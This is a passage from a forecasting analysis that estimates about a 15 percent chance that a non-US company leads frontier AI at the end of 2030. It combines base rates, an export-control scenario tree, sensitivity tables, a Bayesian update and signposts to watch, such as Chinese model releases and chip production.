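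Even if forecasters underestimate the chance that a company catches up with the leaders, they may not underestimate the chance that it passes them. DeepSeek reached third place with its own version of OpenAI's reasoning models, and a company can repeatedly reach the top three this way without ever being first. China's lag on the ECI has ranged from about four to eight months since early 2025, while forecasters went from ignoring DeepSeek to declaring that China had caught up.

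If forecasters tend to underestimate how quickly non-US companies catch up, that would affect the chance of one overtaking US companies mainly if it meant the gap was smaller than people thought. But the measurements behind the five-month estimate already include R1 and K3. A forecaster who starts from today's gap and then raises the chance because earlier forecasters did not predict those models would be counting them twice.

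## Combining the evidence into an estimate and updating it

We estimate about a 15 percent chance that a non-US company will lead frontier AI at the end of 2030, the middle of the three dates in the recommended question. Most of the uncertainty comes from one assumption unrelated to export controls.

### Pooling the starting probabilities

Several of the figures so far measure something other than the chance of a non-US lead in three to five years. Laplace's rule gives the chance of a foreign lead at any time. The 47 percent from supercomputing includes Japanese machines, and the prediction markets cover a few months and use a different leaderboard. Lin's 20 percent already allows for the chip shortage, so it is better as a final check than as a starting point.

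The three remaining methods estimate the chance that a Chinese company leads on a fixed date four years away. AI's own record gives 5 to 13 percent, with a midpoint of 9 percent, if foreign leads last a year. Supercomputing's record gives 25 percent. The random walk gives 27, 17, 10 or 4 percent, depending on how strongly the gap tends to return to its usual size.

The four random-walk figures rest on assumptions that can't all be true. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends a plain average in such cases, which gives 14.5 percent. For forecasts that draw on different evidence, it recommends the geometric mean of odds, which did better than the plain average and the median in two large comparisons. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the pooled odds of *n* forecasts are

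*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The pooled probability is *O*/(1 + *O*). For 9, 25 and 14.5 percent, the odds are 0.099, 0.333 and 0.170. Their product is 0.0056 and its cube root, *O*, is 0.177, so the pooled probability is 15 percent.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against using the geometric mean of odds, with the example of two experts who give 1 percent and 10 percent. That method gives 3.2 percent, but if one expert is right and nobody knows which, the correct answer is the plain average, 5.5 percent. In the method's favor, *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) shows that geometric pooling can match the result of treating the experts' opinions as evidence and updating on them. If the experts started from the same beliefs, a plain average can't do this except in trivial cases.

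The dispute hardly matters here, since a plain average of the three methods gives 16 percent. The weights usually matter more than the formula. Supercomputing should get less weight because a government can buy first place. Halving its weight lowers the pooled estimate to 14 percent, which is close enough to keep the 15 percent used so far.

### A scenario tree for the end of 2030

A scenario tree divides the future into branches that exclude each other, estimates the chance of a Chinese leader in each, and weights the results by how likely the branches are:

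*P*(lead) = Σ *P*(branch) × *P*(lead given branch)

Three branches are enough. Under tight controls, officials enforce the November rule on overseas computing power and keep the newest American chips out of China. Under loose controls, Chinese companies get many Nvidia chips through licences, rentals or smuggling. In a major disruption, a law, a pause or a financial crash sets all three American leaders back by about a year compared with their Chinese rivals.

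| Branch | First guess at its chance | First guess at a Chinese lead | Revised chance | Revised chance of a Chinese lead | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight controls | 55 percent | 7 percent | 50 percent | 7 percent | 3.5 points |
| Loose controls | 35 percent | 22 percent | 40 percent | 17 percent | 6.8 points |
| Major disruption | 10 percent | 40 percent | 10 percent | 40 percent | 4.0 points |
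| Total | 100 percent | 16 percent | 100 percent | 14 percent | 14.3 points |

The evidence supports the estimate of 7 percent under tight controls. If the American compute advantage triples by 2030, the estimate falls from 15 percent to 9 percent. Talent, distillation and the automation of AI research together lower it by another two points, to 7 percent.

The first guess of 22 percent for loose controls looks too high. If the advantage stays the same or halves, the estimate is 15 to 19 percent, or about 15 after the same two-point reduction. But the AI Futures Project expects weak enforcement to reduce the American lead to almost nothing by 2030, which would make the chance of a Chinese leader about 50 percent. Giving that view a 5 percent weight adds roughly two points, for a total of 17.

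The probabilities of the two control branches should be closer together than in the first guess. The November rule seems to be working so far. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia are approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, and that the rental price of an Nvidia B300 has fallen 7 percent since the end of October. But Washington loosened its chip policy in January 2026 and tightened it in November, and a new president will take office in January 2029. Enforcement has also been poor. Epoch AI found trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, and the AI Futures Project puts the budget of the agency responsible at only $200 million.

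The disruption branch keeps the figures from the section on talent and money, so adding the three points from that section again would count them twice. A war over Taiwan would belong in this branch only if it hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones, which is far from certain.

Adding up the earlier adjustments gives 12 percent for China instead of 14. That calculation assumed the American compute advantage would double, while the tree gives a 40 percent chance that it doesn't grow at all.

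Companies in other countries add one percentage point, which makes 15 percent for the end of 2030. The table gives all three dates.

| Date | Tight, loose, disruption | Chinese lead in each branch | China | Other countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2029 | 52, 40, 8 percent | 7, 15, 40 percent | 13 percent | 1 percent | 14 percent |
| End of 2030 | 50, 40, 10 percent | 7, 17, 40 percent | 14 percent | 1 percent | 15 percent |
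| End of 2031 | 48, 40, 12 percent | 8, 19, 40 percent | 16 percent | 1 percent | 17 percent |

The figure rises because Chinese chip production should be higher by 2031 and a disruption has more time to happen. All three totals fall within Lin's estimate, read here as 10 to 20 percent.

### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time shows where better evidence would help.

| Input | Values tried | Total for the end of 2030 |
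|---|---|---|
| Pull towards the usual gap | Strong (*k* = 1) to none | 8 to 24 percent |
| Present gap | 8 months to 3 months | 11 to 18 percent |
| Chinese lead under loose controls | 8 to 26 percent | 12 to 19 percent |
| Chance of a major disruption | 3 to 20 percent | 13 to 18 percent |
| Split between tight and loose controls | 70 and 20 percent to 30 and 60 percent | 13 to 17 percent |
| Other countries | 0.5 to 2 percent | 15 to 16 percent |

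The estimate depends most on how much easier it is to catch up with the leader than to pass it. If catching up is much easier, Chinese companies stay close behind almost regardless of export controls. If it is no easier, companies that catch up can go on to pass the leader without extra difficulty. A large change in the likelihood of export controls moves the total by only four percentage points, even though people argue about them far more.

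The present gap is better known. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found strong Chinese open-weight models match closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. The newer figure is consistent with the five-month gap used here.

If a Chinese company leads at the end of 2027, that would be considerable evidence against a strong pull. The random walk gives this outcome a chance of 11 percent with no pull and 3 percent with a strong one, a nearly fourfold difference. Until there is evidence of that kind, a fair range for the end of 2030 is 8 to 25 percent.

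### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count the chip shortage twice. The measured gap of five months already reflects today's shortage, but a forecaster might add to it the 13 months by which the compute formula puts ByteDance behind OpenAI. In a random walk without a pull, the resulting gap of 18 months gives a 1 percent chance of a Chinese leader after four years, compared with 27 percent for a gap of five months. Any estimate that starts from the measured gap and is then lowered because China has few chips *now* makes the same mistake.

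Extrapolating from one release gives a precise date for China taking the lead, but that date changes completely with the starting point. The table extends a line through Kimi K3 from each of three earlier models that were the best Chinese models when they came out. It uses Epoch AI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and assumes that the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year.

| Starting model | Chinese points per year up to K3 | When the lines cross |
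|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 27 | December 2026 |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 20 | June 2027 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | 13 | Never |

People also mistake a win on one leaderboard for leadership. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 had tied GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's text board, but it scored almost four points lower on the ECI. Rankings of American companies' models also vary by benchmark. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that GPT-6 Astra led the ECI in September with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. In software engineering alone, Claude led 167 to 164. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Claude five points ahead on its own general index. Only the general ECI counts for the recommended question.

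Asking a forecaster for estimates at both three and five years helps show whether they are giving the chance that a non-US company leads at any point in the period, instead of the chance that one leads at the end. In the earlier example with invented rates, only the chance of having led at some point rose much between those dates. If the forecaster's estimate rises steeply without a reason such as new chip factories, that suggests they are answering the wrong question.

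The last error is to multiply probabilities as if they were independent when they aren't. Suppose China needs loose controls, plenty of domestic chips and AI progress slow enough for those chips to matter by 2030, and each has a 40 percent chance. Multiplying them gives 6 percent. But loose controls would let Chinese factories import better tools, which might raise the chance of plenty of chips to 60 percent. Slow progress might also be more likely in that case, say 50 percent, because rapid progress would give Washington a reason to tighten the controls. The chance of all three is then 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 12 percent. The scenario tree avoids part of this problem by estimating Chinese chip supply separately for each branch.

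### An update by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the size of an update. The forecaster multiplies the odds by how much more likely the new evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't:

new odds = old odds × *P*(evidence if China leads) / *P*(evidence if it doesn't)

If the best Chinese model is at most three ECI points (about two and a half months) behind the leader at the end of 2027, that would be a clear change. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which mostly come from China, have been an average of eight points behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

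In a random walk with a weak pull (*k* = 0.25), a gap this small appears in about 40 percent of the futures in which a Chinese company leads at the end of 2030, and in about 20 percent of the others. The evidence therefore doubles the odds of a Chinese lead from 0.163 (14 percent) to 0.326 (25 percent). With one percentage point added for other countries, the total chance of a non-US leader rises from 15 to 26 percent.

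If the gap is larger than three points, the ratio is 60/80, or 0.75. China's chance falls to 11 percent and the total to 12. The chance of seeing the small gap is

0.14 × 0.40 + 0.86 × 0.20 = 0.23

So the forecast has a 23 percent chance of rising by 11 points and a 77 percent chance of falling by three. The expected rise and fall roughly cancel, as they should, because a forecaster who expected a higher estimate next year would already have reason to raise it today.

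Errors in the scores make the evidence weaker than this calculation assumes. The 90 percent range for K3's score is five points wide, so a measured gap of three points could really be one or six. If that lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.6, China's chance rises to 21 percent instead of 25. Both scores should also come from the same version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, since updates can shift old scores.

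### Signs to watch

The next Chinese flagship models will provide the first evidence. *国产最大最强大模型GLM-5.5有望月底发布* (凤凰网, 2026) reported that notes leaked in October suggested Z.ai would release GLM-5.5 by early November and that it would perform at the level of Claude Fable. *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026) reported that, as of 23 November, the company's management expected to release it in December. Three days later, The Business Times' sources thought the release could slip into 2027.

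Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, so a Chinese model that matched it in late December would be more than six months behind, and one that matched it at the end of March 2027 would be almost ten months behind. How Z.ai's model scores relative to the leading model on its release date therefore matters much more than whether Z.ai keeps its promise to reach "Fable level".

Kimi K4 will be a better test of the November rule. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, cites a report that overseas Nvidia chips were decisive in developing K3. He doesn't expect K4 until mid-2027 if Moonshot loses all access to those chips. The frontier should be at about 177 points by then if the trend continues. A K4 score of 174 would mean a lag of three months, and 168 would mean a lag of eight months.

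The upgraded Kimi model that Moonshot released in October shouldn't count as K4. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. This limit should have little effect on the recommended question, since Epoch AI leaves many hacking tests out of the general index.

GLM-5.4's ECI score may provide evidence sooner. Z.ai claims that a new design lets the model, which has 750 billion parameters, perform as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. If the score supports this claim, Chinese companies have found another way to make up for their shortage of chips, although American companies could adopt the design too.

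The hardware dates to watch are further away. *AI进化速递丨智谱推出GLM-5.3-FlashX* (漆, 2026) links to a report that Huawei's Ascend 960 supernode, a system that joins many of its next AI chips, will go on sale in the third quarter of 2027. The number of chips matters more than the launch, and memory will probably limit that number.

| Observation | Deadline | Change in the total, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
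| GLM-5.5 is out and within four ECI points of the leader | March 2027 | Up 2 |
| GLM-5.5 is not out, or only matches Claude Fable 5 | March 2027 | Down 1 |
| Kimi K4 is out and within four points of the leader | March 2027 | Up 3 |
| Kimi K4 is not out | September 2027 | Down 2 |
| US officials withdraw the overseas rule or license most requests | June 2027 | Up 2 |
| US officials refuse most requests and prosecute evasion | June 2027 | Down 2 |
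| Huawei makes more than 1.5 million H100-equivalents in the year | December 2027 | Up 2 |
| CXMT already makes 100,000 wafers of high-bandwidth memory a month | December 2027 | Up 2 |
| CXMT makes fewer than 45,000 | December 2027 | Down 1 |
| The best Chinese model is at most three ECI points behind | December 2027 | Up 11 |
| The best Chinese model is more than nine points behind | December 2027 | Down 8 |

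The sizes of these changes are judgements, except for the two for the ECI gap, which come from the random walk. The changes also overlap. A strong Kimi K4 would narrow the gap at the end of 2027, so a forecaster who has already added three points for K4 should add only eight for the gap. The 15 percent already accounts for the reported delays to GLM-5.5 and the start of the November rule.

### Scoring the forecast before 2030

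A forecast of 15 percent will receive a Brier score of 0.02 on 31 December 2030 if an American company leads, and 0.72 if not. Shorter-term questions about the same causes give earlier and more frequent feedback. The table compares forecasts that fit the estimate above with those of an imaginary forecaster who is more optimistic about China.

| Question | This estimate | The optimist |
|---|---|---|
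| Will Z.ai release GLM-5.5 by 31 March 2027? | 65 percent | 85 percent |
| Will a Chinese model match GPT-6 Astra's ECI score by 31 March 2027? | 50 percent | 80 percent |
| Will Moonshot release Kimi K4 by 30 June 2027? | 55 percent | 80 percent |
| Will the overseas rule be in force on 31 December 2027? | 75 percent | 50 percent |
| Will the best Chinese model be at most three ECI points behind on that date? | 23 percent | 60 percent |
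| Will a Chinese company lead the ECI on that date? | 5 percent | 30 percent |

If Z.ai releases GLM-5.5 in time and the rule stays in force, but the other four answers are "No", the average Brier score will be 0.13 for this estimate and 0.33 for the optimist. Someone who answered 50 percent every time would score 0.25. If the rule were withdrawn and the other five answers also favoured China, the optimist would do much better.

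The six questions are not independent tests, because most of them depend partly on how strictly officials enforce the November rule. A lucky guess about enforcement could improve several scores at once. The questions about release dates also provide little evidence about the pull, the input that matters most. The two questions about the gap and the leader at the end of 2027 deserve the most attention, and it would help to ask them again every year.

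Conditional questions can test the branches of the tree. A forecaster could make two estimates of the ECI gap at the end of 2028, one assuming the overseas rule has stayed in force and one assuming it hasn't, and score only the estimate whose condition came true. If the gap were still about the same as today after two years of strict enforcement, the 7 percent for tight controls would be too low.
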